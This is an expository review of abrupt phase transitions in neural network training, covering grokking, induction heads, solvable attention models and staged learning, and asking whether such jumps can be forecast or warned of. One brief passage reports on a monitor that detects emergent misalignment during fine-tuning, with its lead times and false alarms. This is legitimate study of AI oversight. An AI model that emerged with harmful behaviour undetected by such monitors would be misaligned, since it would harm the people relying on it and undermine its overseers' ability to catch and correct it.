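# Abrupt phase transitions in neural network training and whether they can be anticipated

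## What counts as an abrupt transition, and what it would mean to anticipate one

An abrupt transition in neural network training, also called a phase transition, is a short stretch in which performance on a task rises sharply after changing little for a long time. Most of the well-studied cases come from transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, and many involve very small transformers that learn a single artificial task. Researchers can examine the inner workings of these small models, and they know in advance what a correct solution to the task looks like.

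At each training step, the network receives a batch of examples and makes a prediction for each one. A formula called the loss turns the errors into one number, and an optimizer then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in a direction that lowers the loss. Models that predict sequences of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) normally use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

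Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). Every step used a fresh batch of 256 random sequences, so memorising old examples did not help. The loss settled at a mediocre value and hardly moved between steps 50 and 150, then dropped quickly to its optimum while accuracy rose sharply. During the flat stretch, called the plateau, the model already got the first output right, which takes only copying. The emergence time is the step at which a model first solves the task to a stated criterion, so requiring 99% accuracy gives a later emergence time than requiring 50%.

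Two training runs with the same data and settings still differ, because each starts from random weights and usually sees the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed, and the ability under study appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Someone who has only the checkpoints can narrow the timing of a transition only to the interval between two of them.

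### Attention, and a number for how concentrated it is

Transformers move information between tokens through attention. At each position in a sequence, a unit called an attention head gives a weight to every token available to it. The weights are never negative and sum to one, and the head outputs a weighted average of information from those tokens. Early in training the weights are usually close to equal, so each of *T* available tokens gets about 1/*T*. If the task depends on a few particular tokens, training may end with nearly all the weight on them, which is called sparse attention. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) argue that many abrupt transitions happen because sparse attention develops slowly at first and then reinforces itself.

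Shannon entropy expresses how spread out the weights are. For weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on it is

*H* = −Σ *a*ᵢ ln *a*ᵢ.

If four tokens each have a weight of 0.25, the entropy *H* is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. If the weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. The effective number of tokens is *e* to the power *H*, which is 4 for the even weights and about 1.2 for the concentrated ones.

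Entropy takes little compute to measure, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer to the task. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a head that puts 0.97 of its attention on the right token from one that puts 0.97 on the wrong token. Gopalani and Hu instead measured the share of attention on the positions the task requires, which they could define only because they knew the solution. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 and was already climbing while the loss was flat.

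### Two early cases

Two papers from 2022 set off most of this research. For *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on part of the table for an arithmetic operation, such as division modulo 97, and tested it on the rest. Each number was an abstract symbol, so the model could learn about it only from the equations it appeared in. In the most dramatic run, which used half of the division table for training, accuracy on the training equations was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

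In grokking, a model starts to generalise to unseen examples long after it has fitted the training examples. According to Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, the researchers who named it discovered it by accident, after they left a model training for much longer than usual.

The rise looks sudden on a logarithmic scale of steps, but nine-tenths of the run lies between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. The extreme feature of this case is the delay, and Power and colleagues chose the run's settings to bring it out. They left off weight decay, a pressure towards small weights that in other runs helped generalisation more than anything else they tried. The delay also depended on the amount of data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries available for training, removing a further 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation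 by 40–50%. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic, so it is not a fixed property of any of these tasks.

The other case concerns language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, at Anthropic, analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. They were interested in a circuit called an induction head, which needs two attention layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. A head in a later layer uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to whatever followed it, and raises the probability of that continuation. After one "Mrs Dursley", the next "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. (It also makes the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", and they observed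 exactly that.)

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the gain was under 0.15 nats. By about 5 billion tokens it was roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training, in models of many sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and one-layer models, which cannot form them, never gained much from context.

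Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, and for the larger models Olsson and colleagues had as few as 15 points in training to compare. They therefore also changed the architecture so that each head could include information from the previous token in what it matches on, which normally requires two layers. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning and deeper models developed it earlier. In a separate test, removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain from context. They did not run this removal test on their full-scale models, so the evidence there remains correlational.

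The transition also appears in Pythia, a family of public language models with published checkpoints. Howe found that the models' advantage on repeated random sequences rose from 0.022 nats at 1.07 billion tokens to 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint examined.

### Training time, model size, and a word from physics

An abrupt transition, as the term is used here, happens over the steps of a single training run. Much of the public argument about sudden abilities is instead about changes across model scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined emergence as performance that stays near random in smaller models and rises well above random beyond some critical size or amount of computation. Each point on such a curve is a separate model.

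A jump during training can occur without a jump across model sizes, and vice versa. For example, the induction-head transition happened at roughly the same point in training, and produced roughly the same gain, in models of very different sizes. The two kinds of jump can still be linked, because if larger models reach a transition within their training budget and smaller ones do not, comparing the finished models will show a jump across sizes.

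Both literatures use the term "phase transition". Olsson and colleagues cautiously called the change they saw "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting". The analogy fits in that a system changes its overall behaviour within a narrow range, but much of the physics does not carry over. Ice melts when something outside it raises the temperature, whereas a network can change abruptly without any change to its training settings. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the settings that matched the window of their transition, and Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, saw the loss plunge with procedure and settings held constant. Physicists also describe the equilibrium on either side of a transition, but a network is still changing when its transition comes, so it has no equilibrium to describe. Finally, physics defines perfectly sharp transitions for idealised,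 infinitely large systems, whereas a transition in training always takes some number of steps.

As some physical systems approach a phase transition, their fluctuations grow and they recover more slowly from disturbances, so the transition can be anticipated. Other transitions can occur without these signs. We therefore can't infer that a change in a neural network will have warning signs just because it is called a phase transition.

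### Whether the jump is in the model or in the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model must produce five digits, each correct with probability *p*, and gets credit only if all five are right. If errors are independent, its accuracy is *p*⁵. As *p* rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 0.002 to 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks on a graph like a flat line followed by a jump. Meanwhile, the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

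Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the metric, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer as entirely right or wrong, the ability appeared suddenly in the larger models. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models performed above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, two metrics that give either full credit or none accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also produced jumps in vision models by defining a metric with a cutoff.

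The argument is good, but it is about change over model size, and they say it does not show that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Some jumps also remain under a smoother metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those where discontinuities remain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through their intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, and found that the probability of the correct answer, a continuous quantity, began to rise sharply at a tipping point, just as accuracy did. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models that learned addition from different seeds still fell into separate clusters when the score was a continuous function of the loss.

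Transitions over training time provide more direct evidence that abruptness isn't just a product of the chosen metric. In experiments by Gopalani and Hu and by Zucchet and colleagues, the loss itself, with no threshold applied, stays nearly flat and then falls. On Schaeffer and colleagues' account, cross-entropy should improve smoothly even when a metric based on it jumps.

This reply fits the two founding cases less well than the later ones. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the total loss shows only a small bump, where it improves visibly faster, because it averages over many tokens that have nothing to do with repetition. The jump appears in the difference between two losses, which is still a continuous measure. In grokking, the loss on held-back equations rises from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then falls. Accuracy, an all-or-nothing metric, shows almost none of this,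 but it did not create the late fall in the loss.

The abrupt transitions in the loss are real, but some of the underlying changes in the network are gradual, as Gopalani and Hu's attention measure indicates. If everything inside the network changed at the same moment as the loss, there would be no earlier signal from which to anticipate the transition.

### What anticipation would mean

Developers would like advance notice of abrupt transitions so they could stop unpromising runs and save computation, as Irina Rish of the Université de Montréal told Communications of the ACM. Safety researchers want it because, as Olsson and colleagues point out, dangerous behaviour could emerge as abruptly as a useful skill.

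"Anticipate" can mean several things, however. A forecast uses only what is known before the run begins: the data, the architecture and the training settings. It can therefore inform the decision whether to start the run. But it predicts the same transition time for every seed, so it misses the variation between seeds. That variation was modest in Howe's 30 runs, where the slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest.

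A warning relies on a precursor, a measurement taken during the training run that changes before performance does. A measurement that changes together with performance is a tracker, which may help explain what the network has learned but gives no advance notice of the transition.

Trackers are easy to mistake for precursors because both correlate with the transition. In Howe's experiment, one rule raised an alarm when an early-layer head began attending to the previous token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. Another raised an alarm when the training loss fell below a threshold, chosen in hindsight to make the rule perform as well as possible. Rank correlation did not distinguish the two rules, since both scored 0.977 at ordering the 30 runs from earliest to latest. But the head rule gave a median of 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the run, while the loss rule gave 50 steps.

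A useful warning therefore needs a reported lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and the transition. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports lead times for a monitor that detects harmful behaviour emerging during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In the 24 runs where both the behaviour and the alarm crossed the danger threshold, the alarm came before the behaviour in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead was zero steps, so the monitor tracked the behaviour fairly accurately but did not usually anticipate it.

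Lead time is of little use without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that sounds at step one of every run would have the longest possible lead time. Howe defines this rate as the share of runs without a transition in which the alarm sounds. To produce such runs, Howe removed all repetition from the training data or used one-layer models, which cannot form the circuit. Stopping ordinary runs early is not enough, because a correct alarm can then count as false. If a run ends at step 10,000 but would have made its transition at step 12,000, an alarm at step 9,000 would count as false. The fine-tuning monitor had a version of this problem, since all five of its false positives came in runs that later crossed the threshold.

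The warning also has to outperform a simple baseline, most obviously the loss curve, which every developer already has. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes an internal measurement that separated a disturbed image model from a healthy one after 25 batches, when the difference in loss was still within the noise. That would be an advantage over the loss curve, but the result rests on one seed per condition and on thresholds picked afterwards. The paper calls for an analysis over many seeds before anyone quotes 25 batches as a detection time.

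Researchers still have to find a measurement that meets all these criteria. Zucchet and colleagues note that researchers can typically derive measures of hidden progress only after an ability has emerged. Howe knew to watch the previous-token head because earlier research had already analyzed the induction circuit.

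## Theory: why attention to a few tokens is learned suddenly

A theory of abrupt transitions has to explain why the loss stays flat for so long and then falls so quickly. If it also identifies what changes first inside the network, researchers can look there for a precursor. Zucchet and colleagues reduced the problem to one attention pattern and one weight matrix, making it simple enough to solve almost entirely by hand.

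### One attention pattern and one matrix

The input is a sequence of *T* tokens, each a list of *d* random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/*d*. The correct output is the last token multiplied by a fixed matrix, which the model has to learn. The other *T* − 1 tokens don't affect the correct output.

The model takes a weighted average of all *T* tokens and multiplies it by its own matrix, *W*. The weights come from one adjustable score per position. Softmax converts these scores into weights that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In an ordinary transformer the scores depend on what the tokens contain, but here they depend only on position, as if the network had already learned to tell relevant content from irrelevant. The model therefore only has to learn which position matters and which matrix to apply.

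At the start all scores are equal, so every token has a weight of 1/*T*, and *W* is zero. From this starting point, two numbers describe the whole course of training. The weight alignment *w* is how far *W* has moved towards the correct matrix. It starts at 0, and the perfect solution has *w* = √*d*. The attention gap Δ*a* is the last token's score minus the score of any other token (the others all stay equal). The share of attention on the last token is then

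α = 1 / (1 + (*T* − 1)*e*^(−Δ*a*)).

The loss is half the mean squared error, and training moves both numbers downhill on it:

rate of *w* = α(√*d* − α*w*)/*d* − (1 − α)²*w* / (*d*(*T* − 1))

rate of Δ*a* = α(1 − α) × [*w*(√*d* − α*w*)/*d* + (1 − α)*w*² / (*d*(*T* − 1))]

In both equations, the first term is the signal from the relevant token and the second is the effect of the irrelevant ones. At the start of training, *w* grows at a rate of 1/(√*d*·*T*) and Δ*a* does not grow. While *W* is zero, the output is zero regardless of where the attention goes, so moving the attention can't reduce the error. *W* gets only a faint signal, because the last token makes up just 1/*T* of the average.

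Once *W* is partly right, attending more to the last token reduces the error, so Δ*a* starts to rise. The last token then makes up more of the average, which strengthens the signal for learning *W*, and a better *W* increases the benefit of attending to it. This feedback speeds up the learning of both *W* and Δ*a*, so the loss falls abruptly.

*Focus and Dilution* (2026) found the same order of events in a simplified transformer on Markovian data, in which each token depends on what came just before it. In the first stage, the outer layers change while the attention parameters hardly move. In the second, the attention parameters grow while the outer layers hardly move. In this setting, however, attention first gathers on the most frequent tokens, which may not be the ones that matter for the task.

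### How long the plateau lasts

Near the start, α is close to 1/*T* and both *w* and Δ*a* are small. If we keep only the largest terms, the equations become

rate of *w* = (1 + Δ*a*)/(√*d*·*T*)

rate of Δ*a* = *w*/(√*d*·*T*).

The data and the architecture now enter only through √*d*·*T*, the sequence length times the square root of the dimension. This product sets the time scale of the plateau, so the plateau lasts twice as long if the sequence length doubles or the dimension quadruples.

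From these simplified equations, Zucchet and colleagues derived the time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε:

time = (√*d*·*T*/2) × ln(ε·√*d*·*T*).

They also simulated the full equations and measured how long the loss took to fall to 20% of its starting value, which corresponds to ε = 0.8. The plateau length closely followed 1.51·*T*^0.99·*d*^0.49, so the exponents are almost exactly the 1 and ½ that the time scale implies. (They fitted this law to sequences of 4,096 tokens, in some of which the relevant token appears more than once, and it depends on length and repeats only through their ratio.)

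The formula with the logarithm gets the scaling roughly right but overestimates the wait. For *T* = 512 and *d* = 64, it gives about 16,600 units of time, whereas the fit gives about 5,600. The logarithm would also raise the measured exponent of *T* to about 1.1. The formula is inaccurate because it relies on the simplified equations long after they stop being accurate. In this example, those equations reach the required loss only when *w* is about 40, although the correct value is 8.

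A better estimate is possible with a short calculation that is not in the paper. It keeps the exponential growth of attention, which the simplified equations drop. As long as attention on the last token is small, α is approximately *e*^(Δ*a*)/*T*, and the effect of the irrelevant tokens is minor. The equations are then

rate of *w* = *e*^(Δ*a*)/(√*d*·*T*)

rate of Δ*a* = *w*·*e*^(Δ*a*)/(√*d*·*T*).

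Dividing the second by the first shows that Δ*a* grows by *w* for each unit of growth in *w*, so Δ*a* = *w*²/2. If we put this back into the first equation, the time needed to reach a given *w* is √*d*·*T* multiplied by the area under the curve *e*^(−*u*²/2) between 0 and *w*. This is half of a bell curve, and its total area is finite. However large *w* becomes, the time cannot exceed

√(π/2)·√*d*·*T* ≈ 1.25·√*d*·*T*.

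This is the estimate of the plateau length, and it has no logarithm. For *T* = 512 and *d* = 64 it gives about 5,100, 8% below the fit. We expect it to be somewhat low because it leaves out the drag from the irrelevant tokens and the time the loss takes to finish falling.

The same calculation shows how the wait is divided up in this example:

| Time | Weight alignment *w* (target 8) | Attention gap Δ*a* | Attention on the last token | Fall in loss so far |
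|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | none |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 4,900 | 2 | 2 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 5,120 | 3 | 4.5 | 15% | 11% |

After 95% of the wait, the loss has fallen by less than 1%, but *w* is already a quarter of the way to its target. Weight alignment is therefore a precursor in this model, but as with Gopalani and Hu's attention measure, researchers can compute it only if they already know the solution. At the same point, attention on the last token has grown sevenfold but is still only 1.4%, and most of its growth comes near the end.

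Attention to the last token keeps rising slowly towards 100% long after the loss has dropped, because softmax can give that token all of the attention only if Δ*a* becomes infinite. Meanwhile, *w* overshoots √*d*, which compensates for the missing attention, and then slowly comes back down. The loss surface is steepest and most curved around the transition, which limits how large a training step can safely be there.

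### What the solvable model leaves out

The derivation assumes gradient flow, meaning infinitely small steps on the average loss over all possible data. It therefore doesn't cover the noise from random batches or the usual optimizer for transformers, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Time in this model is continuous, and converting it into a number of steps requires the learning rate. The derivation also assumes long sequences, a high dimension, exactly uniform attention at the start and a matrix *W* that starts at zero.

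Some of these assumptions matter little. Zucchet and colleagues trained the same small model from random weights five times with different seeds, using random batches of 32 examples and setting *T* and *d* to 256. The two equations still described the loss, attention and alignment quite accurately. In full transformers trained with Adam, the plateau and the sharp fall remain, but the exponents differ.

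The equations also leave out chance, which is a more serious omission for forecasting. They always start from the same point, so they can't account for differences between seeds. And they describe only one attention pattern, whereas an induction head needs two.

### Networks without attention jump too

Plateaus followed by sudden improvement were known before transformers existed. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed them in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. Such a network has no attention, and a single matrix could compute the same function. Since these networks also improve suddenly, an abrupt transition in a transformer isn't by itself evidence that attention caused it.

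Saxe and colleagues split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength *s* that says how strong the correlation is. In a network with two weight matrices, the strength that the network has learned for one mode is a product *ab*, where *a* comes from the first matrix and *b* from the second. Training changes them as follows, with τ as a time constant set by the learning rate:

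τ × rate of *a* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)

τ × rate of *b* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

The growth of *a* is proportional to *b*, and the growth of *b* is proportional to *a*. If both start near zero, neither can grow quickly. When the two are equal, their product *u* = *ab* obeys

τ × rate of *u* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*),

which gives an S-shaped curve. Take a mode with *s* = 1 whose product starts at one millionth. It needs 5.8τ to reach 10% of its final value, then only another 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90%. If the product starts a thousand times smaller, the wait lengthens to 9.3τ and the rise still takes 2.2τ. The learning time is also inversely proportional to *s*, apart from a logarithm, so the network learns strong correlations before weak ones.

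The flat stretch here occurs near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in at least one direction, as at the top of a mountain pass. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so training is slow until the network has moved far enough in the downhill direction to pick up speed. The network can't be stuck at a poor local minimum, a point from which every small change makes the loss worse, because deep linear networks have no local minima except the best solutions.

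These exact solutions also require uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, very small steps, and initial weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues simulated training from small random weights, where the modes do interfere, and found that the solutions were still a reasonable approximation. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the same task, although they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

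Once the relevant token dominates attention in the one-pattern model, the loss is approximately (α*w* − √*d*)²/(2*d*), so it depends on a product of two learned quantities, as in the linear network. Zucchet and colleagues point out this connection and accept that other circuits in a transformer might also cause sudden transitions. Sparse attention is best seen as one instance of a wider mechanism, in which each of two parts of a network has little effect until the other has improved.

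Attention adds a reason for the initial signal to be weak. In a deep linear network, the length of the plateau depends on the initial weights and the strength of the correlation. In the attention model, it grows with the number of irrelevant tokens, even if the relationship to be learned stays the same. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the plateau does grow with context length, and that intervening on the attention removes the effect.

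### Why several patterns arrive in stages

Most real tasks need more than one attention pattern. A network that has to learn several often moves from one saddle to the next, so its loss falls in steps. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes this saddle-to-saddle learning in a simplified attention model. Heads become active one at a time, and each learns the strongest feature not yet learned. The loss drops when a head learns a new feature and plateaus while the model is near a saddle, where the gradient is zero.

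Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied how several attention heads learn to divide up the work. They generated sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends on a fixed number of previous ones. In their main example, it depends on the last 12 tokens, divided into three groups of four. Each group has its own matrix, which converts the group's tokens into evidence about the next token. Groups closer to the next token influence it more.

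A transformer with one layer and three heads can solve this task by assigning one head to each group, and trained models reach this arrangement indirectly. At the start, all three heads spread their attention evenly. By step 60, all three concentrate on the nearest group. By step 300, one has moved to the second group while two remain on the first. By step 1,000, each head attends to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive, because the heads all learn the same pattern, and the later phase cooperative.

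Comparing the full model with separate transformers, trained with access to only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens, showed what it had learned at each stage. The full model's predictions came close first to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. So at each stage, the full model learned both where to attend and how to use the information there.

#### From heads to tensors

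To explain this order, Yüksel and colleagues simplified the task to one of predicting numbers, with a single relevant position in each group. A head *k* then consists of a matrix *V*ₖ, which it applies to the tokens, and a list of attention weights *s*ₖ over the positions. Together these specify one matrix for every position: the matrix *V*ₖ scaled by the attention that the position receives. Stacking these matrices gives a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor. If *P* is the sum of the tensors from all heads, and *G* is the tensor of the correct solution, the loss is

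½‖*G* − *P*‖² + a constant,

where ‖*G* − *P*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. Training has become tensor factorisation: the heads have to reproduce *G* as a sum of terms, each of which is a matrix multiplied by a list of weights. Every term is again a product of two learned parts, so the slow start and the acceleration carry over from the simpler models.

The heads compete at first because they are so similar. They all start with nearly uniform attention and nearly zero matrices, so they get nearly the same gradient, which is dominated by the strongest pattern. Yüksel and colleagues prove that if *h* identical heads start with at least as much of the strongest pattern as of any other, they all converge on that pattern, and each supplies 1/*h* of the required matrix. The network is then at a saddle. Learning more of the first pattern would no longer reduce the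 loss, and because every head's attention is already concentrated, the softmax barely responds to changes in the scores.

Eventually one head diverges from the others. Its matrix begins to fit the second pattern while its attention is still mostly on the first position, so it applies the new matrix to the wrong token. The other heads cancel this error by moving their own matrices in the opposite direction, and this correction fades as the diverging head shifts its attention to the second position. The same opposing movement appeared in a small transformer trained on the original Markov-chain task. This supports the theory fairly strongly, because many theories predict stages but few would predict the opposing movement.

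#### What determines the number of stages

How clearly the stages separate depends on how strong each pattern is relative to the next. When each group's matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next one's, the loss showed three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3, there were still three stages, but they were less clearly separated. When the matrices were equally large, there were only two stages. The model first learned one pattern, chosen by chance, and then learned the other two simultaneously.

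The random initial weights also matter. When all heads started identical, the model learned only the first pattern, because nothing could make the heads diverge. Smaller initial differences made the later stages slower. According to the theory, heads that start a small distance ε apart stay together for a time that grows at least in proportion to ln(1/ε). The random seed can therefore affect when later transitions happen, through a mechanism that the single-head model lacks.

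When the training dataset was below certain sizes, the model went through fewer stages and learned fewer patterns. With 600 training samples, it attended to the first two groups and gave very little weight to the third, even after it had begun to fit the noise in the data. Further training on too little data therefore doesn't necessarily bring the next transition, so a forecast based only on the number of steps could predict a transition that doesn't occur.

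When Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers on a recall task that requires an induction head, the attention patterns in both layers formed in a single transition rather than in stages. This is plausibly because each layer of an induction head is of little use without the other, whereas each group in the Markov chain improves the predictions by itself.

The optimizer may matter too. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same phases when they changed the optimizer, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that a simplified version of Muon removes one-at-a-time learning in deep linear networks and in linear attention, which omits the softmax. Muon is a newer optimizer that evens out the size of an update across different directions, so a network can learn weak patterns alongside strong ones. The paper suggests that full transformers might also lose their stages under Muon, but leaves the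 analysis to future work.

The proofs for several heads rest on stronger assumptions than the experiments do. They assume that tokens are independent, which they are not in a Markov chain, that the matrices of the different patterns have nothing in common, and that no two patterns are equally strong. Training is again gradient flow with unlimited data. The proofs also treat each phase separately and assume a suitable starting point for it. For the departure of the second head, they also assume that the other heads adjust much faster than it does and that it never returns to the first pattern. The proofs explain the order of the stages well, but they give no formula for the length of each plateau.

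### When the structure of the data removes the plateau

In the Markov chain, researchers set the importance of each pattern by hand. Language instead has a hierarchy, in which words form phrases and phrases form clauses. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers on artificial grammars with this kind of structure. A root symbol expands into two hidden symbols, and each hidden symbol expands into two visible tokens. The model reads the first three tokens and predicts the fourth. The third and fourth tokens come from the same hidden symbol, so they are directly connected. The first two tokens are connected to the fourth only through the root.

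The grammars differed in how many expansions were likely for each symbol. In a dense grammar many pairs are likely, and in a sparse grammar only a handful are. ("Sparse" here describes the rules of the grammar and has nothing to do with attention.)

The transformers learned dense grammars one level at a time. They learned to use the third token after a number of training steps proportional to the vocabulary size *V*, and the first two after a number proportional to *V*³. With 48 symbols, the plateau between these two stages spanned about three powers of ten in training steps. On sparse grammars, the loss fell to its final level in a single descent, after a number of steps roughly proportional to √*V*.

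The second stage vanishes in sparse grammars, where the two parts of the structure need similar amounts of training. In a dense grammar, they need very different amounts. This fits the results from the Markov chain, where stages merged as the patterns became more equal. The second stage does not vanish because there is little left to learn from the first two tokens, since the improvement they offer relative to the first stage is larger in the sparse grammar than in the dense one.

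Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the first exponent in each case from a model even simpler than a deep linear network. The model is a table with one adjustable number for each pair of symbols, trained with Adam. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so the speed of learning depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

In a sparse grammar, an entry in the table gets a useful gradient only when its first symbol occurs, which is in about one of every *V* examples. This reduces the signal by a factor of *V* but the noise only by √*V*, so learning takes about √*V* steps, up to a logarithmic factor. In a dense grammar, the signal is the weak correlation between the two tokens, and the distance each entry has to move is proportional to the same correlation. These cancel, and the remaining noise makes the time proportional to *V*. Plain gradient descent, which doesn't divide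 by the noise, would need time proportional to *V* for the sparse grammar and *V*² for the dense one.

This derivation does not cover the second stage of dense grammars, so the *V*³ law there is so far only a measurement, with a fitted exponent of 3.04 ± 0.34 on vocabularies of 12 to 48 symbols. The derivation also requires small batches. For sparse grammars, the transformers used larger batches than it allows, so Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta treat the derivation as a heuristic for those transformers. The measured exponents also depend somewhat on how emergence time is defined. For the first stage of the dense grammar, the exponent rises from 1.05 to 1.45 if emergence is timed when the loss has nearly finished falling instead of when it has fallen halfway.

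### Whether theory leaves room for a warning

In the model with one attention pattern, the weights change well before the loss does, which suggests that a warning is possible in principle. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. They studied the first half of an induction head, in which a single attention layer has to copy the previous token at every position. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable for a given amount of training data, rather than following training over time. The calculation accounts for both the fit to the data and a preference for small weights.

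With few training sequences, the most probable pattern is uniform attention. As the data increase, copying becomes a competing solution, though at first a less probable one. In the main example, the two are equally probable at around 300 sequences, and beyond that point the most probable solution jumps from uniform attention to copying. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. Networks trained with Adam on different amounts of data switched to copying where the theory predicted.

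For linear attention, which has no softmax, the same theory instead predicts a second-order transition, which is continuous and preceded by growing fluctuations, and then a gradual shift from uniform attention to copying. Lavie and colleagues conclude that these fluctuations could serve as a warning in linear attention, but that copying in softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

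This conclusion is too strong for a single training run. The theory compares finished networks trained on different amounts of data and does not describe how one network changes during training. The weights could still move early in a run with ample data, as they do in the model of Zucchet and colleagues. The calculation also assumes very wide networks, long sequences, strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on complex solutions) and independent random tokens. Lavie and colleagues leave open whether adding the second layer of the induction head would change the type of transition.

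Their theory also gives a formula for the critical amount of data at which the jump occurs, which grows roughly as *L*(ln *L*)² for sequences of length *L*. Someone who knew the task and the training settings could use it to forecast how much data the network needs to learn copying, even if no measurement during training gave any warning.

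## Experiments that change what a model attends to

If slow attention learning causes the plateau, a network that starts with the right attention pattern should learn without one. We can check this with the equations of Zucchet and colleagues, in which attention and a weight matrix each speed up the other's learning. In the earlier example, with 512 tokens and a dimension of 64, the loss takes about 5,600 units of time to fall to 20% of its starting value. A short calculation that is not in their paper fixes one part and trains the other. If all attention is fixed on the relevant token, this takes only about 50 units, and the loss falls fastest at the beginning, so there is no plateau. If the matrix is fixed at its correct value and attention is trained, it takes about 530 units, most of which is still a plateau.

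Changing attention during training tests this directly. Researchers can also copy attention patterns between saved checkpoints of a finished run. Copying takes less compute and works on language models that someone else has trained, but it shows only what a model lacks at one point in training.

### Steering attention in small transformers

Gopalani and Hu used summing neighbouring numbers for most of their experiments, with a single attention head and linear attention. They also trained small transformers on six other tasks: computing running totals, adding numbers of up to four digits, rearranging a sequence by a given permutation, counting how often each element occurs, reversing a sequence, and copying it. Reversing and copying had very brief plateaus. On several of the harder tasks, the model solved an easy part during the plateau. On the addition task, it got the leading digit right,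 which is always 0 or 1, and on the permutation task it produced the right numbers in the wrong order.

In the main task, the model mostly repeated itself on the part it couldn't yet do. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations of different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). They were distinct when they entered the attention layer and nearly parallel when they left it, plausibly because an attention head that hasn't learned which tokens to attend to passes much the same mixture of tokens to every position. When Gopalani and Hu made the correct output a single repeated number, the loss had no visible plateau.

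Language models go through a similar stage. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, another open language model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on these models, so the link with attention in them is only an analogy.

In the small transformer, the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant from a chosen step onwards. A factor of 10 applied from the start made the model converge sooner and kept the similarity below about 0.6, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau. The effect in both directions is good evidence that attention matters, but the method is flawed because linear attention has no softmax to keep the total weight fixed. Multiplying some weights by 10 therefore also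 strengthens the whole signal from those positions.

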